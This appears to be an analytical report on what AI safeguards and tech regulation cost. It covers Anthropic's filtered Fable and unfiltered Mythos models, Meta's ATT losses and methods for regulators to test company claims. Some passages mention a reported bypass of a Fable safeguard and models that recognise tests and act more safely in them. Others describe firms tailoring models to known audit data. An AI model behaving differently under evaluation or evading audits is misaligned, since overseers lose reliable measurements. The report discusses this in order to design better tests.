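To convert requests into sessions, assume that every session has five requests. If the biology questions were scattered at random, a fallback on 2.1% of requests would mean a fallback in about 10% of sessions, which contradicts Anthropic's figure. But people tend to ask several questions on one subject. If the biology questions all fall in the same 3% of sessions, nearly all of those sessions have a fallback, and the total is about 3%. That leaves room under the 5% limit for fallbacks on cybersecurity and on requests that deserved to be blocked.

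Long tasks, by contrast, are more likely to trigger the filters, because an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps by itself, can trigger them at each step. If the filters flag 1% of steps at random, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one fallback (1 − 0.99^50). That alone could explain a rate like the one on Agents' Last Exam, even without an unusual amount of biology. The share of affected work could also grow as customers give models longer tasks, unless the filters become more precise.

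### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which limited some requests about AI development without telling users. Anthropic reversed the decision within days. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company promised that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

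Anthropic had hidden the limits to launch quickly, but later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests and so cause very few false positives. By Anthropic's account, a visible filter must therefore either cover more requests or launch later.

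Outside testing is less reliable when a model's limits are hidden than when they are visible. For example, a hypothetical model would solve 80 of 100 tasks without limits, but hidden limits on 20 of the tasks would cut its successes on them from 16 to 8. A tester would record a score of 72 and no refusals, and would reasonably conclude that the model is weaker than it is and that its safeguards don't affect its performance. If the limits were visible, the tester could set those 20 tasks aside, find that the model solves 64 of the other 80, and report how much of the work the safeguards affect.

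Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before the launch, so its count of fallbacks would have missed any tasks that the hidden limits affected. There is no sign that many of its tasks involved AI development, but an outsider had no way to check. Testers had to search the logs to find even the visible fallbacks, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log instead of in the answer.

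The visible version seems to leave Fable with a lead in AI research and development. In September, Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on five tasks in this field, and it scored 35.03%, compared with 32.10% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. There is no score for Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear how much larger the lead would have been without the filters.

### How the filters changed after the launch

The US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

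The same post describes the deliberate "safety margin" behind many of the false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which makes harmful ones less likely to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic therefore chose to accept many of the false positives, and better technology could reduce them only by separating harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

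Some customers concluded that the model itself had become worse. An outside testing firm soon found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, according to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports a drop of about 10 points since June on one coding benchmark, Apex Sway. This report is brief, second-hand and limited to a single test, so it is better evidence that the score fell than of how far it fell.

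Anthropic introduced a retrained biology classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail. Users can now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. If the reduction applied equally to all the harmless requests in the calculation above, the share of traffic affected would fall from 2.1% to 0.3%.

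The update helped researchers in biology and drug development least, although they had lost the most at launch. Fable still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic says it started with such broad filters because waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The dates support this, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable was available for about 40 of those days, which programmers and lawyers would have lost if Anthropic had held the model back until then. Biologists would have gained nothing from the delay, since they would have been using Opus in either case.

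Anthropic could also have launched with the narrow weapons filter it had used on earlier models, which would have spared both the biologists and everyone else from the broad filters. It rejected this option because the new model performed so well on laboratory problems that Anthropic was no longer certain a narrow filter would be enough. Whether the broad filters were justified therefore depends on how dangerous the unfiltered model would have been if misused, which can't be determined by measuring blocked questions.

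### Fable 5.1 against Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released an updated pair on 1 September. According to ITPro, the company said that Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a fall from 10% of security requests to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains part of the change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to do so when only the compiled, machine-readable version is available, because attackers more often work that way. It blocks significantly less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does.

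The card also includes scores for the same model under both sets of safeguards, a comparison outside testers could not produce. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 science and engineering tasks, such as physics simulations and formal proofs, which the model carries out by typing commands.

| Model | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 45% |
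| Fable 5 | 42.0% |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, a difference of about 8%. As paddo notes, Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Mythos attempted each task 10 times and Fable 15 times, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap is somewhere between almost nothing and 10 points.

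The five-point gap matters because customers pay more for Fable than for Opus to get a better model. On this test, Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 leads it by only 3.5, so the filters removed more than half of that advantage.

The 60% cut in false positives also brought no measurable reduction in the loss on these tasks. The gap between the models with and without filters was 3 points in June and 5 in September, though the uncertainty is large enough that the loss may have stayed the same or fallen. Fable 5.1, even with its filters, scored almost 11 points higher than Mythos 5, so within three months the general public had a better model for this kind of work than Anthropic's selected partners had received in June.

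The result on one test does not represent the rest. The card's summary gives a single score for both versions on every other benchmark. For cybersecurity tasks, it reports no results for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers trigger so consistently that the model performs almost the same as Opus 4.8. A security professional without special access therefore gets almost none of the improvement on these tasks from two newer generations of models.

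The fallback also has a small safety drawback. When Anthropic ran its standard behavioural tests on the complete system, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on several measures because the older models that took over were less well aligned. Those models are also less able to help someone cause serious harm, so the fallback may still be worthwhile.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the two differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced a 20% price cut, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and said the models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors. Both versions have these improvements, so the gap between them does not narrow.

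More relevantly, Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations can apply for access to Mythos. For a laboratory that qualifies, the main burden becomes the time and paperwork of applying. A student or independent researcher with no organisation to apply through still has to use Fable.

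## Company warnings checked against what happened

Anthropic could measure the gap between Fable and Mythos because it had the same model with and without the filters. Nobody can run a whole market both with and without a new rule, so people usually check a company's warning by waiting to see what happens. This shows little unless the company named an outcome and a date, and the rule took effect in roughly the form the company feared. Few warnings about privacy or AI rules meet both conditions. Meta's estimate of what Apple's tracking prompt would cost it comes closest.

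### Meta's $10 billion estimate

In April 2021, Apple's iOS 14.5 iPhone update began requiring every app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, a policy Apple calls App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Press reports and analytics firms suggested that roughly 80–85% of people who saw the prompt refused. For those people, Meta lost the device identifier that had linked an ad on Instagram to a later purchase in a shop's own app. This made it harder for Meta to show advertisers what their ads had achieved and to learn who should see the next ad.

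On Meta's earnings call of 2 February 2022, Dave Wehner, then its chief financial officer, told analysts that the effect of iOS on the business in 2022 would be "on the order of $10 billion". Fortune (2022) reported that Meta's shares had fallen 25% by the middle of the next day. That fall doesn't measure the harm from Apple's tracking prompt, because on the same call Meta also forecast slow growth and said it was losing users' time to TikTok.

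The estimate had a sensible baseline. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022), an analyst asked how the company had separated the effect of Apple's changes from that of the economy. Susan Li, then vice president of finance, answered that Meta had modelled its revenue with and without the ability to use data as it had before ATT. The $10 billion is therefore the difference between modelled 2022 revenue with the prompt and without it.

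Meta's published accounts, from Meta (2023) and Meta (2024), show only the first of those two situations:

| Year | Revenue | Change in revenue | Change in ads shown | Change in price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $117.9 billion | +37% | – | – |
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | −1% | +18% | −16% |
| 2023 | $134.9 billion | +16% | +28% | −9% |

Meta's revenue fell by $1.3 billion in 2022, but the strong dollar alone reduced it by $6.0 billion, and at constant exchange rates it rose by 4%. The reported fall is therefore a poor test of Meta's estimate, which was almost eight times as large. The estimate implies that without Apple's restrictions revenue would have been about $126.6 billion, which is 7% more than in 2021, or 12% more at constant exchange rates. That is believable for a company that had just grown by 37%, though growth was slowing for other reasons too. The lower price per ad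 is consistent with worse targeting, but also with weak demand and the shift to short videos, which earned less than Meta's older formats.

The estimate covered only 2022, so the recovery in 2023 does not show that it was wrong either. Revenue in 2023 might have been higher still without the prompt. On the call about the results for late 2022, Li said that ATT was "still certainly an absolute headwind", according to Search Engine Land, although Meta was making progress in reducing its effect. A year earlier, Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had described that work as a multiyear effort to rebuild the advertising systems to perform well with less data. The revenue loss therefore shrank partly because Meta spent money to reduce it, and a full account of the cost would include that spending.

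Misleading investors is illegal, which is a reason to take the figure more seriously than a claim in a lobbying letter. But Meta was losing ground to TikTok, and blaming Apple was convenient. In the same answer, Wehner also complained that Apple's rules spared web browsers and so favoured Google's search ads. And because Meta gave only the model's result, outsiders could not check how it had estimated what would have happened without the prompt.

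### Losses for advertisers and small shops

Sandberg also said that Apple's changes "continue to hurt small businesses more", because Meta could repair its measurements more easily for large campaigns. Two studies, one of them a randomised comparison, support this part of the warning.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments inside the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. For most of each campaign's traffic, Meta's software continued to target people likely to buy, which requires data from the advertiser's own website or app. For a small share, it targeted people likely to click on the ad, because Meta can record clicks without that data. In both parts, the researchers withheld the ads from some randomly chosen users to measure how many purchases the ads caused.

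The median cost of gaining one extra customer was $38.16 with the outside data. With the median loss in effectiveness from removing that data, the cost rose 31% to $49.93. Around 90% of campaigns did worse without the data, and small advertisers lost much more than large ones.

Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it because of its findings. The larger problem is that the experiment models a cruder loss than the one ATT caused. After ATT, Meta kept looking for buyers with the data it still had instead of falling back on counting clicks, so 31% may be too high for the effect of Apple's prompt. The experiment also changed one advertiser's campaign at a time while the rest of the market stayed the same.

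Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied what happened after the prompt arrived. The share of people who clicked fell by 37% in Meta campaigns that relied on outside data, relative to campaigns by the same advertisers that did not. Total revenue at online shops that had depended heavily on Meta fell by between 8% and 40%, depending on the method, relative to shops that had depended on it less. Most of the loss fell on smaller firms.

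The top of that wide range may be too high. In their June 2024 draft, Aridor and colleagues gave a single headline figure of 39%, based on 1,801 online shops. They split the shops into two groups at the median share of revenue that came from visits through Facebook or Instagram. That median was only about 1%, and the share was rarely above 18%. A shop that gets a few percent of its sales through Meta cannot directly lose a third of its revenue when Meta's ads get worse. The recorded share understates Meta's role, since people who see an ad often come back later through a search engine. Even so, something else may have hurt the same shops in the spring of 2021, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping. The two groups had moved in parallel during the year before, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

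The split by size in the draft is even more extreme. Its estimates are differences in logarithms, which convert to percentages as e^β − 1. Small shops had a relative fall of 68% (β = −1.132), while large ones had a rise of 17% (β = +0.158) that could be due to chance. A second dataset of 222 shops, most of which did depend on Meta for their advertising, gives more believable results. Orders from new customers fell by 28.5% at the more dependent shops, as one would expect when ads can no longer reach them, while orders from returning customers did not change by a statistically significant amount.

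The draft also allows a rough outside check on Meta's $10 billion estimate, and on this evidence the estimate was probably about right. Before ATT, the average advertiser in one of the draft's datasets spent 73% of its combined Meta, Google and TikTok budget on Meta. Afterwards that share fell by about 6.8%, or some five percentage points, and most of the money went to Google. Meta's estimate is close to that, at 7.9% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. However, these advertisers were mostly online shops, which ATT hit harder than most, and their total budgets may also have changed.

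### Warnings about AI laws

OpenAI withdrew the best-known threat over an AI law after two days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the EU's draft AI Act at University College London on 24 May 2023. Perrigo (2023) reported his warning in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. That Friday he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*.

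Altman's remark was about what OpenAI would do if it could not comply with a draft of the Act, so the fact that OpenAI still offers ChatGPT in the EU does not make it false. He told Reuters the same week that he had heard the draft would be "pulled back". The final Act gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties, which began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI never announced that it was unable to comply, so the remark was never tested. Headlines had presented it as a prediction, which looked wrong within days.

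California's Senate Bill 1047 drew more formal warnings in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that it would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken the country's lead in technology. In OpenAI's (2024) letter of 21 August, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere", quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Google and Meta also wrote against the bill, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models.

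None of these predictions gave a number or a date. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A warning about a particular provision can at least be compared with what companies do under it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no such comparison is possible.

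A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and audits. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed and published its compliance framework in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their headquarters in San Francisco, which is weak evidence against the claim that any state AI safety law drives companies away. It provides very little evidence about SB 1047's likely effects, because SB 53 omits the parts companies objected to most, and the leading developers were already voluntarily doing much of what it requires.

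Mueller (2021) predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller expected the annual cost to pass €10 billion by 2025. This warning came from the Center for Data Innovation, where Mueller worked, rather than from a company. Tech Monitor describes the center as part of a pro-industry American think tank. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also estimated that a small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000.

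Mueller had built the total from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies for the European Commission. CEPS objected in a public reply, CEPS (2021), that the study's cost figures applied only to high-risk systems, and that the highest of them assumed a company that was not already doing any of the required work. Most of the gap between the two sides comes from two disagreements, which ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes. They disagreed about how many AI systems the law would count as high-risk, and about whether to include the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Mueller included that cost, but Commission staff said counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system.

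The total is roughly a product of four numbers:

cost = spending on AI × share that is high-risk × extra cost on that share × share of firms not already doing the work.

In a hypothetical case, firms spend €100 billion, and compliance adds 20% to the cost of high-risk systems. If 10% of the spending is on high-risk systems and half the firms already comply, the law costs €1 billion. If 40% is high-risk and no firm complies yet, it costs €8 billion. The two sides' estimates could therefore differ eightfold even if they agreed on every engineering detail. Their disagreement about existing procedures is about the baseline, meaning how many firms already comply.

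The five years are over, but the forecast remains unchecked because the high-risk duties behind most of the estimate have not started. Under an amendment to the Act, they apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Companies may have spent money on early preparation, but they cannot have spent €31 billion on these duties by 2025. That is a result of the legislative calendar, not evidence that compliance is cheap. Industry's own cost expectations seem to have fallen, however. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That figure is less than a third of Mueller's annual figure for 2025 and is also a forecast.

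### Watermarks in ChatGPT and Gemini

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output. When the model has several plausible next words, the watermark uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can detect it over a few hundred words. Teachers and publishers would like such a tool, and two companies have produced very different evidence about how much watermarking would harm an AI product.

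The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working watermark and had not released it. Nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. Google tested its own watermark, SynthID, by adding it to its chatbot Gemini's answers to a random share of live users' requests and comparing how often people clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that they found no statistically significant difference between the rates with and without the watermark across about 20 million responses.

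Google's test is much stronger research than OpenAI's survey, but it measured only whether the watermark makes an answer worse to read. OpenAI asked people how they would react to being identifiable. A student may find a watermarked essay just as good and still switch to another chatbot because a teacher can now detect it. Google's test did not measure that kind of switching, because people were only rating individual answers in Gemini.

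Respondents said what they would do, which may not match what they would actually do. The survey also gives only the share of users who would cut back, while revenue depends on how much each of them does so. If 30% of users reduced their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%, compared with 30% if those users all left. Because the question specified a rival without a watermark, the answers describe what OpenAI would risk by acting alone. A law that required watermarks from every large provider would leave those users fewer alternatives, although they could still download an open model and run it without a watermark.

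Some of the lost use would also be use the watermark is meant to discourage. If the people who leave are mainly those passing off ChatGPT's work as their own, OpenAI loses revenue because the watermark is working. A better test would be to announce a watermark in only some countries and compare actual use over several months. Neither company has published such a test.

### How cost forecasts have fared in other industries

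AI rules are too new to have a track record, but governments have been forecasting the cost of environmental and safety rules for decades. Harrington and colleagues compared such forecasts with actual costs and found that 12 were too high and 6 too low. This doesn't prove that industry exaggerates costs, though people often cite it as proof. If each of the 18 wrong forecasts had been equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in four.

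Most of the forecasts also came from government agencies. Companies had some influence on them, because agencies rely on industry for cost data. Companies also tend to complain when an official estimate is too low but not when it is too high, so officials mostly correct the low ones. Exaggeration by companies can therefore inflate official estimates. But some laws also led agencies to publish the maximum cost rather than the most likely one, and the 12-to-6 split does not show how much of the error came from company exaggeration.

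A rule's total cost is the amount of work done multiplied by the cost per unit, and the forecasts often got the amount wrong. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a filter at $1 million each, and only 700 do so. The rule costs $700 million instead of $1 billion, even though the agency was right about the price of a filter. The public also gets 30% less protection than promised. Harrington and colleagues blame such errors on incomplete compliance and the difficulty of working out the baseline. Legislators and agencies also sometimes weakened a rule after the agency had estimated its cost, so the final version required less.

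Forecasts of the cost per unit for the environmental and workplace rules were too low about as often as they were too high. But rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, consistently had lower unit costs than expected, apparently because firms could choose their own methods and found cheaper ones that nobody had foreseen. For AI, this would favour rules that set a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, over rules that prescribe a particular filter. Researchers working on refusal training, for example, sharply cut the loss of accuracy within about a year by changing the method.

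Later reviews mostly agree that forecasts run high. In each of ten surveys of comparisons between predicted and later costs, the prediction was higher in most cases. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), which argues against inflated estimates, attributes them to poor data, cautious assumptions and "static analysis", meaning forecasts that assume firms never adapt. Its cases include a limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, and the control of acid rain. A report arguing a thesis tends to include cases that fit it, and even neutral reviewers can study only the rules that someone went back to check.

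The record is also limited to rules that took effect. If legislators drop the rules that would have been most expensive, the surviving ones will look cheaper than the warnings suggested, even if every warning was honest. The bias could equally run the other way, because a company that exaggerates convincingly may defeat a cheap rule, and its warning is then never tested. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the delay to the EU's high-risk duties and Google's decision to keep third-party cookies each removed a chance to compare warnings with actual costs.

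### Products that never appear

The companies' best argument is that constraints can lead them to delay, withhold or never build products, and tests of existing products can't detect those losses. For example, Europeans waited nine months longer for Meta's AI assistant after Meta's dispute with regulators over its training data, and measures of the assistant's quality don't include that wait.

Researchers can estimate how many products a rule prevented by comparing how many new ones appear before and after it. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) did this for the EU's data protection law in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. The loss is more serious than the closure of some unpopular apps, because nobody can predict which new apps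 will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successful apps.

Apple's prompt seems to have done less lasting damage. Advertising technology firms had predicted substantial harm to the supply of apps. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over the 18 months around the change. The June 2026 version reports that the number of apps on the App Store dipped because fewer new ones arrived, then quickly recovered. Users' reviews showed no meaningful fall in quality or engagement. One of the researchers, Alessandro Acquisti, also worked on the low 4% estimate of what cookies are worth to publishers. Other studies of ATT, which Aridor and colleagues summarise, largely found fewer downloads and weaker incentives to develop new apps, and some developers began charging for apps that advertising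 had paid for. Users would notice that last change, but it would not show up in a count of apps.

Companies also argue that small burdens add up. DIGITALEUROPE counts nearly 40 new EU technology regulations in six years and says its members' compliance costs rose by 13% in that period. Studying any one rule would not capture this combined cost, because each team of lawyers and engineers works on several rules at once. However, the 13% figure comes from members' own reports, and the association estimates that the AI Act costs far less than cybersecurity rules, €3.3 billion a year compared with €60.2 billion.

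Of the warnings about other people's losses, the one about small shops that relied on Meta's ads held up most clearly. Apple, which imposed the rule, did not bear the shops' losses, and Meta's recovery in 2023 does not show whether the shops recovered too. Some may have closed, and others may never have opened because finding their first customers had become too expensive.

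## How a regulator could test a company's claim

Nobody could check most of the warnings about AI laws, because the companies gave no numbers or dates, or because the rule never took effect in the form they feared. A regulator can avoid both problems by having the company state its claim precisely and testing it before the rule is final. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Restate the warning.** The company commits in writing to an outcome, the size of the change, the people it will affect and a date.
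2. **Fix the baseline.** This is usually the same product at the same time without the constraint.
3. **Register the analysis.** Before anyone sees results, the regulator records which data it will use, how it will calculate the loss and what result would count against the claim.
4. **Measure.** The regulator measures both the loss and the protection that the constraint provides.
5. **Publish the range.** The regulator reports the result of every registered analysis with its margin of error.

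The same steps work for a company that says its safeguard costs almost nothing.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends checking exactly what a company claims, what it tested and whether the test supports the claim. For example, a company might offer a lower score on a mathematics test as proof that a rule will make its chatbot useless. The score could be accurate and still not show that the chatbot would be useless.

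Sometimes no single baseline is right. Before the Chrome experiment, nobody knew what technology advertising firms would use without Privacy Sandbox. The CMA's guidance to companies taking part, *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023), treated keeping cookies and removing them without a replacement as two extremes, with the true baseline somewhere between them.

Registration matters because analysts can often get different answers from the same data without falsifying anything. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,200 versions of a model that estimates what share of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change. The standard version put the share at 32%. Versions with nearly the same accuracy gave estimates from −11% to 48%. Among those that also passed several other quality checks, the range was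 1% to 32%.

A company could search for a version of its product in which a safety or privacy constraint reduces performance by a lot or a little, and disclose only that version. An auditor with the training data and code would not detect the search, because running the code reproduces the disclosed model. Chou and colleagues conclude that only a plan registered in advance would reveal it. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields from insurance to hiring, and found that no field requires such a plan.

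If a regulator publishes its full test plan in advance, the company can tailor its model to the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a platform that knows the auditor's reference data can always pick a model that looks fair and honest, as long as at least one fair model fits those data. The regulator should therefore publish the outcome it will measure and its method, but keep the test questions secret. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, so that anyone can later verify that it did not change them.

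### Tests on the model

The most direct test compares two versions of one model, with the constraint on and off, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. For a filter, the company only has to provide access to the model with the filter disabled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes access to versions without refusals or classifiers among the kinds that outside evaluators can use. For a constraint built into training, such as differential privacy, the company has to train the model twice, which it may be able to afford only on a smaller scale.

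This comparison isolates the constraint's effect on the chosen tasks, but it doesn't show how customers will react. It can also mislead, because models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave more safely in tests, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. If a model becomes extra cautious when it recognises a test, the comparison will overstate how much safety training reduces its performance for customers. Using real past requests as test questions makes this less likely.

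The model may also change during the test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker one without notice when their servers are overloaded. If that happened only while the constrained version was answering, the constraint would seem to have caused the drop in performance. The regulator can largely prevent this error by sending each question to both versions at the same time.

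A regulator can test the constraint at several strengths to check whether a company's warning is based on the strictest setting. Suppose a filter can stop 97% of harmful requests while blocking 0.5% of harmless ones, or stop 99% while blocking 6%. A company that warns of losing 6% of its customers' harmless requests is describing the stricter setting. If the rule requires the filter to stop 95% of harmful requests, the loss will be at most 0.5%, because the looser setting already meets the rule. The company must tune the product separately for each setting, since a configuration that suits one may work badly at another. The regulator should also test the exact setting that the rule would require, because performance can drop suddenly between two others.

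If a company refuses to cooperate, independent researchers can build a similar system from open models and data, as Kandpal and colleagues did to test whether a useful language model needs unlicensed text. They need computing power and expertise, but not the company's permission. If the system works, it disproves a claim of impossibility, at least at that scale, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the company's own engineers might have succeeded.

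### Tests on live users

Only a randomised comparison on live users shows whether a constraint makes people use a product less or abandon it, though it can't show what would happen if every competitor had to adopt the same constraint.

The constraint has to apply where nobody can bypass it. The CMA warned testers that if an advertising firm only hid cookies from an auction, bidders could still use cookie data they had obtained elsewhere. In a chatbot test, the storage system should enforce a data limit. Telling the chatbot to ignore old conversations it can still read would be a weaker test.

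Rare outcomes require large groups. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its January 2026 classifiers, and a proposed rule might double that to 0.10%. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The calculation is

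7.85 × 0.0014988 / 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000.

With 47,000 requests in each group, the regulator would expect about 24 refusals in one and 47 in the other. With 5,000 in each, it would expect two or three and five, and would detect the difference about 15% of the time at best. The number needed falls quickly when refusals are more common or the gap is wider:

| Refusal rate without the constraint | With the constraint | Requests needed in each group |
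|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1.5% | 2.7% | 2,200 |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 47,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 863,000 |

To learn how often ordinary customers are refused, a regulator needs a random sample of real traffic. If it wrote its own questions, even 47,000 of them, the refusal rate would depend on which questions it wrote. Reviewers would need to read only the blocked requests to judge which were harmless, so the review would take little time.

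The formula assumes that requests are independent, but one person often asks several similar questions. If each user contributes ten requests and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 89,000. Detecting the same increase among biologists would take 47,000 requests from biologists in each group, or about 1.6 million requests per group overall if biologists send 3% of the traffic.

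A regulator can also test a filter's decisions without affecting anyone, by running the old and new filters in the background on the same requests. If the new filter blocks everything the old one did and more, about 16,000 requests are enough, because the regulator only has to count the extra blocks. This test measures refusals but not whether users leave because of them.

### Comparisons between countries and company records

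Where a rule already applies in one country, a regulator can compare the change there with the change in a similar country without the rule:

effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without it).

A regulator can compare a country that adopted the rule with one that did not. This requires records from before the rule and two markets that would have followed the same trend without it. The comparison can measure how a whole market responds, including competitors, which a test inside one company cannot. But it fails if something else affects the market in one country at the same time, or if the company shifts business across the border.

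Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers. Internal documents described by Reuters (2025) showed that scam ads then fell in Taiwan. They also showed that Meta's software displayed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. In a simplified case, two countries each bring in $100 million, and a rule in one blocks $10 million of ads, of which $8 million moves to the other. Revenue is then $90 million in the first country and $108 million in the second. The formula gives a loss of $18 million, the difference between the two, but the company has lost only $2 million overall. If both countries adopted the rule and the ads had nowhere else to go, the company would lose $10 million in each. A regulator therefore needs the company's figures for every country.

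The same documents show what a regulator can learn from a company's own forecasts and experiments. Meta's staff estimated that implementing verification for all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. In the few places that required verification, the cost had so far been small. The documents also indicate that Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, a detail that would help a regulator set a deadline.

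Some internal forecasts are specific enough to test directly. According to a summary of court filings against Meta by Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, the company's growth team had concluded by 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. This account is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the forecast it describes includes an outcome, a size, a population and a period.

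An internal forecast shows what staff believed, and they may have been wrong. People who leak documents or sue a company also tend to choose the most damaging documents. A regulator should therefore request every forecast and experiment on the subject, including those that showed no effect. If the company publicly warned of a much larger effect than it forecast internally, it should have to explain the difference.

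### Ways to distort a test

A company can exaggerate the loss from a constraint by building the constrained version badly. Outside engineers should therefore have a fixed period to improve that version, and the regulator should report results from before and after their changes. The engineers should also be free to improve the unconstrained baseline, because improving only the constrained version would make the loss look too small. The CMA asked its testers whether they had used the systems they planned to run after cookies disappeared, and which other techniques they had left out.

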